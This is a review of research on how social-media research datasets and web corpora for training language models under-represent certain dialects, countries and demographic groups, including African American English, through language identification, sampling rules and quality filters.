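Tweet length explains only part of the gap. White-aligned tweets were identified as English more often in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and the exception was Twitter's labels for the longest tweets. Among tweets of more than ten words, the gap was 5 percentage points or less for every identifier. For three of the four identifiers, it was widest among the shortest tweets, and 41.7% of all AA-aligned tweets had five words or fewer. Blodgett and O'Connor calculate that if an analyst measured opinion from tweets that Twitter labelled as English, opinions from AA-aligned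 writers would be underrepresented by 27% relative to white-aligned ones among the shortest tweets (1 − 54.0/73.7).

Blodgett and colleagues also proposed a fix. When *langid.py* rejects a tweet, their program calculates how much of it comes from the African-American, white and Hispanic vocabularies, and accepts it as English if the total is at least 90%. On tweets from 2014 that the program had not learned from, this raised the share of strongly AA-aligned tweets recognised as English from 80.1% to 99.5%. They selected these test tweets using the same vocabulary scores that the fix relies on, so the full 2014 sample of 2.2 million tweets provides better evidence. In that sample, the fix accepted an additional 5.4% of messages, and a manual check of about 200 of the sample's tweets found no mistakes.

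Blodgett and colleagues' fix depends on census data and coordinates, which are unavailable for many dialects. Jurgens and colleagues (2017) proposed a more general remedy that needs no information about the writer's neighbourhood. According to the survey *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018), they had observed that language identifiers tend to do worst on the English of people with the lowest socio-economic status, because the training text contains so little of it. They collected text from a wider range of places and dialects and used it to train a model that reads character by character and can assign different languages to different words in a message. In a trial on health-related tweets, the model substantially increased the amount of usable text from under-represented populations.

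Language identifiers also recognise only a fixed list of languages. *The growing amplification of social media* (Alshaabi, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2021) applied a newer program, FastText-LID, to 118 billion tweets from 2009 to 2019. FastText-LID could recognise 173 languages, while Twitter's labels covered at most 73. The two mostly agreed in later years, because eight languages made up 80% of tweets. The choice hardly matters for a study of English or Japanese, but a researcher studying a language that only FastText-LID recognises can't use Twitter's labels to find posts in it.

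### People who write in two languages

Social-media users may mix several languages within one message, as Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues (2015) point out in *Computational Sociolinguistics*, but many language tools assume that a text is in a single language. Some researchers make a similar assumption about people. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein removed every user with more than 10% of tweets in a language other than English, according to Twitter's labels. Someone who wrote one tweet in eight in Spanish would have had all their tweets removed, including the English ones. Leaving bilingual users to future work, as they did, is a reasonable way to limit a study, but their results describe people who tweet almost entirely in English.

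This rule may also have removed people who wrote only English. Twitter's software wrongly rejected 8.4% of AA-aligned tweets on average in 2013, so many AAE writers could have crossed the 10% threshold through its mistakes alone. Filtering by user can then remove all of a person's tweets, rather than only the misclassified ones. Mocanu and colleagues instead divided each user between languages in their worldwide count, which keeps bilingual people in the data.

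### Keywords, trends and minimum activity

Keyword searches are probably the most common way to collect posts, but few studies have directly tested what they miss. Morstatter and colleagues used the same keywords on both feeds, so their comparison cannot show what the keywords missed. Blodgett and colleagues tried a keyword method before settling on their model. They took the 100 words most associated with African-American neighbourhoods and kept users with at least 10 tweets, at least a fifth of which contained one of those words. This produced 41,774 users with 2.3 million tweets. They abandoned the method because the cut-offs were arbitrary and it could not capture people who use such language only occasionally.

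*DiaNet* (2019), a study of Arabic dialects, similarly argues that earlier collections limited the diversity of their text by starting from a few dialect words. The argument is sound even without a measurement. If researchers select posts for containing certain dialect words, the collection will exaggerate how often speakers of the dialect use those words, and it can't show how they write the rest of the time.

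Collecting posts from trending topics is another form of keyword search, in which the platform chooses the keywords. *Who Makes Trends?* (Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,430 hashtags that trended on US Twitter from July to September 2016. It compared the people who used each hashtag before it trended with US Twitter users in general, inferring race, gender and age from profile pictures. The racial mix of these early users differed significantly from that of US Twitter users for 80% of the hashtags, the age mix for 77% and the gender mix for 61%. Among groups defined by both race and gender, Black women were most often under-represented relative to US Twitter users.

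Part of that last result could be due to chance. Chakraborty and colleagues counted a group as under-represented if its share was below 80% of its share of Twitter users. Black women were 7% of users, so they would count as under-represented in more than a quarter of random samples of 100 users, while white men, at 33%, would in less than a tenth. But group size cannot be the whole explanation, because Black men were a slightly smaller group than Black women and were under-represented less often.

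People who took up a hashtag after it began trending were closer to the overall demographic mix than those who used it earlier. The demographics of a sample of posts about a trend therefore depend on when researchers start collecting.

Researchers often set a minimum number of posts per person to get enough text from each. Arthur and Williams give the clearest figures on how many people this excludes. Requiring at least 10 place-tagged tweets removed only 4% of the tweets but 63% of the users, reducing them from 311,843 to 114,565. They had a good reason for the rule, since people who tweet often in a region are more likely to live there, and it improved the fit between tweets and population. But reporting only the number of tweets would hide how many users were removed.

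### Names and faces that software cannot classify

Researchers who infer writers' age, gender or race usually discard anyone they cannot classify. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein dropped 33% of accounts because the first name was too rare in US birth records. This rule removes joke names and pseudonyms, but it may also remove immigrants whose names are uncommon among people born in the United States. Chakraborty and colleagues required a profile picture with exactly one recognisable face, which cut their sample from about 4 million users to 1.7 million.

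The software also makes mistakes about the people who remain. On 100 pictures labelled by volunteers, it matched the majority label for gender 88% of the time, for race 79% and for age group 68%. It had no category for Hispanic people, who make up a large part of the US population.

Neither team could say how the people they dropped differed in age, gender or race, because testing this requires the labels those people lacked. A researcher can still compare the vocabulary and posting rates of kept and dropped accounts. If those differ, results for the classified users probably don't apply to everyone else.

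### Who can collect posts now

Some of these findings were specific to the old Twitter. The 1% cap, the large number of shared Instagram posts and the error rates of particular identifiers depended on products that the companies could change at any time, so the figures are not a reliable guide to X in 2026. Other findings have causes common to all platforms. People who choose to reveal their location will differ from those who don't, short texts give a classifier less information, and requiring a minimum number of posts per person always removes a larger share of the people than of the text.

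Checking how large these effects are today is much harder. Twitter announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to its data, and introduced new prices the next month. A $100 monthly subscription let users read 10,000 posts a month. At that rate, collecting the single day of posts that Pfeffer and colleagues recorded would take about 3,100 years. Older collections are also becoming less complete. Twitter's terms let researchers share only tweet ID numbers, so anyone reusing a collection had to download the posts again. Mourad and colleagues report that one team that did so found about 25% of the data missing.

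Reddit also began charging heavy users of its API in 2023. It cut off Pushshift, an archive from which many researchers had downloaded Reddit posts in bulk, and later restored access only for Reddit moderators. Non-commercial users could still make 100 free requests a minute, which is enough to follow a few communities but too few to sample the whole site quickly.

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to data from platforms that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests can request data that is already public. Those at research organisations can also apply through a national regulator for data that is not public. This second route opened on October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The non-public data could in principle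 cover people who read but never post, whom the other methods in this section miss.

The law has not guaranteed access in practice. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted its public data. Both routes are restricted to research on "systemic risks" in the EU. These include discrimination, so a team studying whether X's software discriminates against speakers of a minority language in Europe has a plausible claim. A linguist who wants to update the AAE collection with American tweets has a much weaker claim, and a company gathering text to train a model has none. The duty applies only to platforms that the Commission has designated, and Reddit was not among the first group, designated in April 2023.

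## Audits of social-media research datasets

X and Reddit now restrict access to their posts, which gives researchers a reason to reuse text that others collected years ago. *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (2025), a catalogue of such collections, cites the new limits and costs as its motivation. A skew in an old dataset can therefore affect research long after the posts appeared.

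Auditors try to establish whose language a dataset contains. They look up or infer an attribute of each writer, such as country or race, and calculate each group's share of the dataset. They then divide that share by the group's share of a comparison population. Both the inference and the choice of comparison population can change the result.

### Languages

Counting datasets by language requires no guesses about individual writers. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for hate-speech datasets in eight languages that are common on social media. They define hate speech as attacks on people because of an identity such as religion, ethnicity or gender. They found 143 candidates and kept the 75 that were documented, available and focused on hate speech rather than general rudeness. Of these, 44 came entirely from Twitter.

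The table gives the number of datasets and annotated texts (texts that people have labelled as hateful or not) in each language. The last column gives the share of each language's annotated texts that are in its largest dataset.

| Language | Datasets | Annotated texts | Share of all annotated texts (%) | Share from the language's largest dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29 | 623,272 | 41 | 16 |
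| Arabic | 12 | 478,326 | 32 | 84 |
| Turkish | 6 | 151,921 | 10 | 66 |
| German | 7 | 120,085 | 8 | 71 |
| Spanish | 7 | 48,861 | 3 | 23 |
| Portuguese | 5 | 46,914 | 3 | 44 |
| French | 6 | 25,486 | 2 | 46 |
| Indonesian | 3 | 14,904 | 1 | 88 |

All of the datasets were in English in 2016, but 39% were by 2023. Arabic is close to English in number of texts, but 84% of the Arabic texts come from a single collection of Jordanian tweets. Without that collection, Arabic would have 7% of the texts and English 56%. Almost as large a share of the German texts comes from one set of reader comments from a regional newspaper.

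Indonesian has the least text of the eight languages, although Mocanu and colleagues found it among the most widely used on Twitter. The shortage is partly due to limited access, as Tonneau and colleagues could not obtain half of the Indonesian datasets they identified, or 38% of the Portuguese ones.

These percentages cover hate-speech research in only eight languages. The search did not include Hindi, Bengali, Japanese or Mandarin Chinese, so the count cannot show which of the world's large languages has the fewest resources. Including more languages could lower English's share but not raise it.

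### Countries that share a language

A Spanish dataset may contain little text from most Spanish-speaking countries. This matters for hate speech detection because the meanings of words and the targets of hatred differ between countries. The verb "fregar" can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador. The Fulani, an ethnic group, are a frequent target of online hatred in Nigeria but not in Britain, so British posts used to train detection software may include none of the insults aimed at them.

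To find out where the writers were, Tonneau and colleagues obtained tweet IDs for 9 of the 15 English datasets that used Twitter, 6 of the 11 Arabic ones and 4 of the 6 Spanish ones. They used the IDs to download location data from Twitter. If a tweet had a geotag, they assigned its writer to the country in the geotag. Otherwise they ran the location in the writer's profile through Google's geocoding service, which converts place names into map coordinates. In a manual check of 50 matches per language, between 92% and 96% were correct.

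They compared the writers' countries with those of three populations. The first was Twitter users who posted in the language on the one day that Pfeffer and colleagues recorded. The second was social-media users in general, approximated by the number of people aged 13 and over who used Facebook and Instagram in the language, as estimated by Facebook's advertising tool. The third was everyone who speaks the language, although the available figures for Arabic and Spanish covered only native speakers.

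The next table shows which countries the datasets over- and under-represent relative to both social-media users and speakers. The correlation compares the writers' countries with those of Twitter users. A value of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Language | Main sources of writers | Also over-represented | Under-represented | Correlation with Twitter users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
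| English | US, UK | Australia, Canada | India, Nigeria, Pakistan | 0.99 |
| Spanish | Chile, Spain | – | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru | 0.43 |
| Arabic | Jordan | Saudi Arabia, Kuwait (slightly) | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq | 0.21 |

Tonneau and colleagues found large gaps between the datasets and English-speaking Twitter, despite the correlation of 0.99 for English. One dominant country can produce a high correlation almost by itself. Suppose four countries supply 50%, 12%, 8% and 6% of a platform's English-language users, and 70%, 14%, 3% and 1% of the writers in a dataset. The correlation is above 0.99, but the last country's share of the dataset is only a sixth of its share of the platform.

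Comparing a dataset with several populations helps to locate the loss, because the ratios multiply:

dataset share ÷ speaker share = (dataset share ÷ Twitter share) × (Twitter share ÷ social-media share) × (social-media share ÷ speaker share)

A hypothetical country has 20% of a language's speakers, 10% of its social-media users, 5% of its Twitter users and 4% of the writers in a dataset. The ratios between successive shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.2. An auditor who compared the dataset with Twitter users would correctly report a modest shortage (0.8), and one who compared it with speakers would correctly report a severe one (0.2). The comparison with Twitter users is a better test of how the researchers searched, but the comparison with speakers matters more to a company that wants to moderate posts from every speaker of the language.

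The researchers who built the Arabic and Spanish datasets mostly intended the skew. The team behind the large Jordanian collection searched for users in Jordan's main cities, and another team chose Chilean keywords because it wanted Chilean Spanish. A dataset of Jordanian Arabic is not biased if researchers apply it to Jordan. Researchers who built English datasets almost never stated a national focus, so someone who downloads one could easily mistake a largely American and British sample for a sample of English in general.

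The English result is also the least reliable, because Tonneau and colleagues could locate the writers of only 8% of the English texts, compared with 27% for Spanish and 52% for Arabic. If people in India reveal their location less often than Americans do, the audit would exaggerate how underrepresented India is relative to its share of English speakers. This problem affects the comparison with Twitter users less, because those users' countries come from the same kind of location data, so the error would partly cancel.

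### Race and gender in two depression datasets

Auditing race or gender requires more guesswork, because few users state either in a standard form. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) examines two Twitter datasets that researchers use to train software to recognise depression. CLPsych covers 475 users who tweeted that they had been diagnosed with depression and 475 other users of similar estimated age and gender. Multitask, which overlaps slightly with CLPsych, covers 1,400 users in each group.

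Even a perfect sample of depressed Twitter users would not have the same make-up as Twitter, because some groups have higher rates of depression. Aguirre and colleagues therefore adjusted the comparison population:

expected share of a group = (its share of US Twitter users × its depression rate) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups)

Men and women used Twitter about equally, but two national health surveys found depression nearly 1.9 times as common in women, so women should make up about 65% of the sample. White people were 60% of US Twitter users. One survey found no significant difference in depression between racial groups, which leaves White people's expected share of the sample at 60%. The other found depression 1.25 times as common among White people, which raises it to 65%.

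Aguirre and colleagues then inferred each user's race and gender from the words in their tweets. In both datasets, the shares of women and White people were higher than expected. Hispanic people were the most under-represented group, and the CLPsych training set contained no Hispanic men. Black people were also under-represented in Multitask.

These shares changed markedly with the method of inference. The team could recover names for 622 CLPsych users, and inferred their race and gender from those names instead of from tweets. By this method, men and Black people were over-represented and women and White people under-represented, the reverse of the main result. Only the shortage of Hispanic users appeared under every method, so it is the only racial gap with firm support in the audit.

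Inferred labels can create such gaps because their errors are uneven. Suppose 20% of the people in a dataset are Hispanic, as in the comparison population. If a program labels a third of them as something else and mislabels 2% of everyone else as Hispanic, it will report a Hispanic share of about 15%, and the auditor will find a shortage that does not exist. Inferring race from tweets is also circular, because a Black or Hispanic person who writes much as White users do may be labelled White. In *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, Aguirre and Dredze (2021) found that vocabulary typical of African American English (AAE) was unexpectedly common among some users labelled as White women in the same data, and they suggest that these labels may be wrong.

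### Why the datasets may differ from the platform

Black and Hispanic Americans are scarce in the depression datasets, even though surveys show that they use Twitter at least as often as White Americans. The surveys count everyone who uses the platform, but the datasets include people with depression only if they announced a diagnosis in a public tweet. Aguirre and colleagues cite research showing that Black and Hispanic people are less likely than White people to receive treatment for depression, so fewer of them may have a diagnosis to announce. People's willingness to discuss a diagnosis publicly also depends on attitudes to mental illness in their community.

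The comparison population may account for some of the gap. Aguirre and colleagues compared the datasets with Americans, but could not remove users from other countries because the data were anonymised. Aguirre and Dredze later found that one set of words typical of the depressed users included "mum", "favourite" and "london". Including British users would lower the Hispanic share of the dataset even if no Hispanic Americans were missing from it. The dates don't match either, since the CLPsych tweets come from 2008 to 2013 and the estimate of Twitter's racial mix from 2019.

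### What the depression models learned

Aguirre and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each dataset to distinguish depressed users from the others. The datasets had so few Black, Hispanic and Asian users that the team combined these users into one category, people of colour. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged users who are depressed with the share of depressed users whom the classifier flags. A perfect classifier would score 1. For the last column, the team resampled Multitask so that each group had the same number of users.

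| Group | CLPsych | Multitask | Multitask, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the classifiers generally work worse for people of colour, but the pattern differs between the two datasets. Women of colour had the lowest score in CLPsych and the highest in Multitask. Scores for men of colour were as high as those for White men in one dataset and far lower in the other. With so few people in these groups, a few unusual users could produce such differences. The confidence intervals are narrow, but they come from resampling the same users, so they give little indication of how well the classifiers would work for other people.

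Equalising the groups narrowed the gap between White men and men of colour from 0.38 to 0.20, mostly because the score for White men fell by 0.15. The score for men of colour rose by only 0.03. In another experiment, the team added equal numbers of users from each group to the training data. The classifier still made more errors on people of colour, so something other than their smaller numbers must have contributed to the errors.

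One possible explanation is that the signs of depression differ between groups. Earlier research on these datasets had found that depressed users say "I" and "we" more than others. Aguirre and colleagues found no such difference among people of colour in CLPsych or among men of colour in Multitask. A classifier that learned from White users to rely on these pronouns would be overgeneralising. The groups were so small that the analysis could have missed a real difference, so this evidence is weak on its own, but later work also suggests that the signs differ. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* compared pronouns and negative emotion words in posts by matched Black and White Americans. The health-technology reporter Shania Kennedy writes that depression models in that research performed significantly better on White people.

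A classifier can also learn coincidental patterns when a group is small. Aguirre and Dredze found that among men of colour in Multitask, talk of the boy band One Direction distinguished the depressed users, while talk of mental health did not. In CLPsych, AAE vocabulary was especially common among the users the classifier misclassified. Aguirre and Dredze suggest that the dataset had too few AAE examples, making the classifier oversensitive to those it saw.

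### Race in language research

In *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, Field, Blodgett and colleagues (2021) reviewed how research on language technology has studied race. They searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of papers in the field, for mentions of race or racism. Of the 165 papers they found, 37 used racism only as a label for abusive posts, and 30 mentioned race only in passing or as a subject for future work. After excluding papers like these and adding some related ones, they had 79, most of which concerned the United States and the English language.

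The papers relied on very few sources for information about race. Nine used the African American English tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had collected, or the model behind them. Eleven used lists of names thought to be typical of Black or White Americans, and ten inserted phrases such as "Black woman" into standard sentences to see whether a program's output changed. None of these sources records how people describe their own race, which can differ from how others see them. Many of the papers adopted the categories of the US census, which treats Hispanic as an ethnicity and not a race, but about two-thirds of Hispanic Americans consider it part of their racial background.

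Names are an especially unreliable guide to a writer's race. Some of the most widely used lists go back to a 1998 study in which psychology students judged which names sounded Black or White. Researchers who adapted that list for another test dropped some of the Black names because they were too rare in their text, which also removed evidence of the shortage. Common names for Black and White American children were not clearly different before the 1970s, so a name list would presumably reveal little about the race of older writers.

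Only the tweets were written by the people whose treatment is at issue. Name lists and template sentences test how software handles text *about* a group, so a program could pass both tests and still mishandle posts *by* its members. The same distinction applies to audits of hate-speech data. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed whom the posts in such datasets attack. A dataset could cover attacks on Black people thoroughly and contain almost nothing that Black people wrote.

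Field and colleagues mention a set of tweets by users who reported their own race. Self-reported data like this would avoid much of the guesswork in the depression audit, but later researchers have made little use of the set.

### Regional English on Reddit

An audit of dialects can compare the language itself instead of the writers. Reddit posts carry no coordinates, so *Language, Place, and Social Media* identified New Zealand English through communities devoted to the country, such as r/newzealand. The study compiled a list of 51 words, 3 grammatical features and 13 word meanings from two discussions among members about how New Zealanders speak. It then looked for the words and grammatical features in Reddit communities for six countries.

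In the national Reddit communities, members' beliefs about their dialect mostly did not match how often its features appeared. Usage still differed systematically between the communities, which suggests that Reddit preserves regional variation. Standard text classifiers could not reliably detect this variation between countries or cities. Models of word meaning did better, and in one of them "chippy" shifted from a potato chip to the nickname of a former prime minister. But only 3 of the 13 meanings changed over time as expected.

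A subreddit about a country also attracts people who live elsewhere. Posting times helped identify these users, and newer word forms were often more common where they were present. A linguist who treated every post in r/newzealand as New Zealand English could therefore mistake a foreign usage for a local innovation. Selecting tweets by their coordinates reduces that risk, but Pavalanathan and Eisenstein found that it produces a younger and more active sample of users.

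The study reports several other limits. Its list of features came from Reddit users, so it could only test features they had noticed. Some regions had too little text, even though the full collection had 4.26 billion words before cleaning. Most dialect research concerns speech, so it is hard to tell whether a mismatch comes from who uses Reddit or from differences between writing and speech. The study did not test X, so it does not establish whether Reddit or X gives a better picture of New Zealand English.

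### Writers whom the audits do not count

An audit can detect the underrepresentation of a group only if it has a category for that group. Aguirre and colleagues classified everyone as a man or a woman, although they note that people outside those categories often have higher rates of depression. Their program used four racial groups and had no label for Native Americans or people of mixed race. It therefore either added these users to another group's share or left them out when the classification confidence was too low.

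Migrants are hard to place in an audit by country. A Nigerian living in London may list Nigeria or London in a profile, and neither captures both influences on that person's English. Tonneau and colleagues also left out datasets that mix languages, as Indians and Nigerians often do in their writing. Some of the text missing from the English count may be in those datasets.

None of these audits records whether a writer has a disability other than depression. Membership of r/newzealand does not show whether someone is Māori, so the subreddit's language could closely match New Zealand English as a whole even if Māori writers were underrepresented. Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models* that public depression datasets often lack information about culture, so they had to collect tweets from depressed users in seven countries to test models across cultures.

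## Audits of web text used to train language models

The depression datasets contain posts by a few thousand people at most, whereas a language model's pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of web pages. Few of those pages come with any information about their writers. Model builders usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new snapshot of the web about once a month, and discard most of it. Auditors have therefore concentrated on which text the builders discard and whose language it contains.

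### From a crawl to a corpus

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google researchers built to train a model called T5, is one of the best-documented web-text datasets. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) traces how it was filtered from an April 2019 snapshot of the web. About 1.1 billion pages were identified as English. Rules then deleted lines that did not end in a punctuation mark and discarded pages with fewer than five sentences, which left 395 million pages. Finally, a blocklist of "bad" words removed every page that contained even one of them, which left 365 million. People often leave out final punctuation in casual writing, so the punctuation rule probably removes a lot of text that resembles social-media posts.

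Many corpora also go through a quality classifier. To train one, developers collect text from sources they consider good and a random sample of text from the crawl. The classifier learns a weight for each word or short phrase, positive if it is more typical of the good sources and negative if it is more typical of the crawl. It scores a new page by adding up the weights and converting the total into a probability that the page came from a good source. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the good sources were Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. This filter and the removal of duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Some newer pipelines instead prompt a language model to grade pages, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field.

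In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent reports tend to describe data filtering vaguely or not at all. Auditors can therefore examine only published corpora and only filters they can obtain or rebuild, so their results may not hold for the private data behind today's leading commercial models.

### What a word blocklist removes

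The C4 blocklist originally kept obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions. It contains ordinary words such as "sex" as well as slurs, including some that the people they target have reclaimed. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 31% of the pages fell in largely sexual clusters. Other clusters were about medicine, science, law or politics.

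The blocklist removed 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the remaining text, because the pages it removed were on average more than three times as long as those it kept. A longer page is more likely to contain a listed word, and a single listed word is enough to remove the page.

Dodge and colleagues used a classifier that Blodgett and colleagues had built from tweets and census data to check which varieties of English the blocklist removed. They labeled each page with its most probable variety. The blocklist had removed 42% of pages labeled African American English and 32% of those labeled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labeled White-aligned English.

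The blocklist explains little of the scarcity of African American English (AAE) in C4. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier to count AAE pages in C4 with and without the blocklist. The blocklist reduced the count by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. Even without it, only about one page in 900 would have been in AAE. The rest of the scarcity must come from the web itself, from Common Crawl's choice of pages or from the earlier filters.

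### Reddit votes as a measure of quality

To train GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit submissions that had received at least three upvotes. Other developers made an open copy of this collection, called OpenWebText. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found that 1% of OpenWebText's websites supplied 75% of its documents, with the BBC and *The Guardian* supplying the most.

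A classifier trained on pages that Reddit users linked to learns which words are typical of those pages. Builders use its scores to decide which other pages to keep, so Reddit users' choices affect the selection of many pages that no Reddit user ever saw. Reddit links also affected GPT-3's training data directly. Pages chosen through them made up 22% of the training mix, while filtered Common Crawl text made up 60%.

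Gururangan and colleagues report that in 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than two to one. The gap between men and women has since narrowed, but a filter trained on the old links would still reflect the earlier users' choices. The links mostly reflect what these users liked to read, rather than how they write, because the collection contains the linked pages and not the Reddit discussions. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the report on an open multilingual model, other researchers found that this use of Reddit links led to models that prioritized US-centric views.

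Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They chose school newspapers because they could match each school's postcode and county to official statistics on wealth, education and population. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places.

Each effect was modest when the others were held constant. Average scores were about 7 percentage points higher in a wholly urban county than in a wholly rural one. Doubling local home values added 1 point, as did quadrupling the size of the school. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject mattered much more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I", "we" or "you"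 lowered the score by 5 points.

The filter gave similar scores to articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets, so a high score did not indicate accuracy. Among Pulitzer Prize winners, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels. The filter measured how closely a text resembled the filter's sources in subject and style, which is only loosely related to the text's quality.

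The school study infers the writers' circumstances from where they live, and it covers only schools that used one website template. Gururangan and colleagues point out that its findings may not apply to social media.

### Filtering by occupation and region

Many websites have a page on which their creators describe themselves. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, found 10.3 million websites with such a page in Common Crawl. They used software to extract the creators' occupations, interests and locations, then ran six quality filters and four language identifiers on another page chosen at random from each site. Developers had used nearly all of these filters for well-known models or corpora.

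The table shows which occupations did best and worst under four of the quality classifiers. The middle column gives the percentage of each occupation's pages that a builder would keep by selecting only the top-scoring tenth of all pages. The last column gives the percentage that a builder would lose by removing only the lowest-scoring tenth. If occupation made no difference, every figure would be 10%.

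| Sources the classifier treats as good | Most often in the top tenth (%) | Most often in the bottom tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers (43), game designers (39) | Home inspectors (31), residential specialists (27) |
| Wikipedia articles | Laureates (35), sopranos (33) | Wedding planners (21), home inspectors (20) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents (32), mayors (30) | Quilters (25), home inspectors (24) |
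| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, as for GPT-3 | Correspondents (38), game developers (37) | Home inspectors (33), estate agents (24) |

Pages by game developers scored highest under the classifier trained on Reddit links, and still scored very high when those links were only a third of its examples of good text. The classifier trained on Wikipedia articles put about 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama" in the bottom tenth. These patterns mostly follow subject matter. Game developers are likely to write about games, and text about games resembles what Reddit users linked to. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations also tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak.

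Regional differences were often small too. The rules that Google DeepMind used for its Gopher model, which check features such as page length and repetition, removed between 26% of pages (Northern Europe and Northern America) and 31% (Eastern Asia). If Eastern Asia and Northern America had started with equal numbers of pages, Eastern Asia would have had about 7% fewer than Northern America after filtering. Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's filter scores and its economic output.

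Language identification produced larger gaps. CLD2, one of four language identifiers tested, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Many of the Asian sites were product catalogues, which all four identifiers tended to score low, but Asia still had the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for subject. The low-scoring pages included English text with unfamiliar names of people, products and places, and text that mixed English with another language. The true gaps may be larger, because the study began by discarding pages that one of the four identifiers rated less than 50% likely to be English.

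The sources of the text are far more uneven than the filters. Dodge and colleagues traced 175,000 web addresses in C4 to the countries that hosted them and found 51.3% in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted in the United States, India had 34, the Philippines 1 and Nigeria 0.3, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. These figures exaggerate the shortage because a Nigerian company may rent a server abroad. But India is also far behind the United States in AboutMe, which relies on the places people mention instead of server locations. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) also finds an advantage for American English in training data and traces it through later stages of model development.

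### African American English in twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues searched for AAE, which they call African American Language, in 12 open, mainly English corpora, again using the classifier built from tweets. They analysed a sample of about 250 gigabytes from each of the four largest corpora. The table gives the percentage of documents for which AAE was the classifier's most likely label.

| Corpus | Documents | Labelled AAE (%) |
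|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sampled) | 20.8 billion | 0.18 |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12 |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12 |
| The Pile | 140 million | 0.08 |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07 |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 0.03 |
| Dolmino | 165 million | 0.03 |
| FineWeb (sampled) | 48.6 billion | 0.03 |
| OLMo-mix (sampled) | 3.1 billion | 0.02 |
| DCLM-Baseline (sampled) | 3.2 billion | 0.01 |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007 |
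| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009 |

RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered, has the highest percentage of African American English (AAE). FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, has the lowest. AAE is about 30 times rarer in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb as a whole. Deas and colleagues included FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because its builders did not intend it to represent everyday language.

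Some of the sampled figures are uncertain. The paper's document counts give 0.39% for RedPajama-v2 instead of 0.18%, and 0.13% for OLMo-mix instead of 0.02%. Even on the higher figures, fewer than one document in 250 has the AAE label.

Deas and colleagues describe African American English (AAE) as underrepresented relative to US demographics. That comparison is relevant to a company whose model will serve Black Americans, but it does not test the filters, because many Black Americans do not write in AAE.

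The bigger weakness is that the classifier was often wrong. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts it had labelled. They found features of AAE in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. A classifier trained on tweets might well give its highest probabilities to pages that list many rappers' names, even if those pages contain no sentences.

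About 42% of the C4 texts that the classifier scored above 0.5 contain AAE, according to an estimate that weights the annotators' judgements by the number of pages at each level of confidence. The annotators also judged that 51% of the texts with AAE features were probably not written by native speakers, including some posts in which companies imitated AAE to advertise. If both rates held for every page with the AAE label, about one C4 page in 6,000 would contain AAE written by a likely native speaker. The true number could be higher, because nobody has checked how many AAE pages the classifier labelled as something else.

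This also affects the study's best-known result about filters. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on RedPajama-v2 texts with an AAE probability of at least 0.8, and on an equal number with an equally high probability of being White-aligned, which they call White Mainstream English. They standardised the scores to compare filters with different scales. Thirteen filters gave the AAE texts lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions were trained to recognise text like Wikipedia's.

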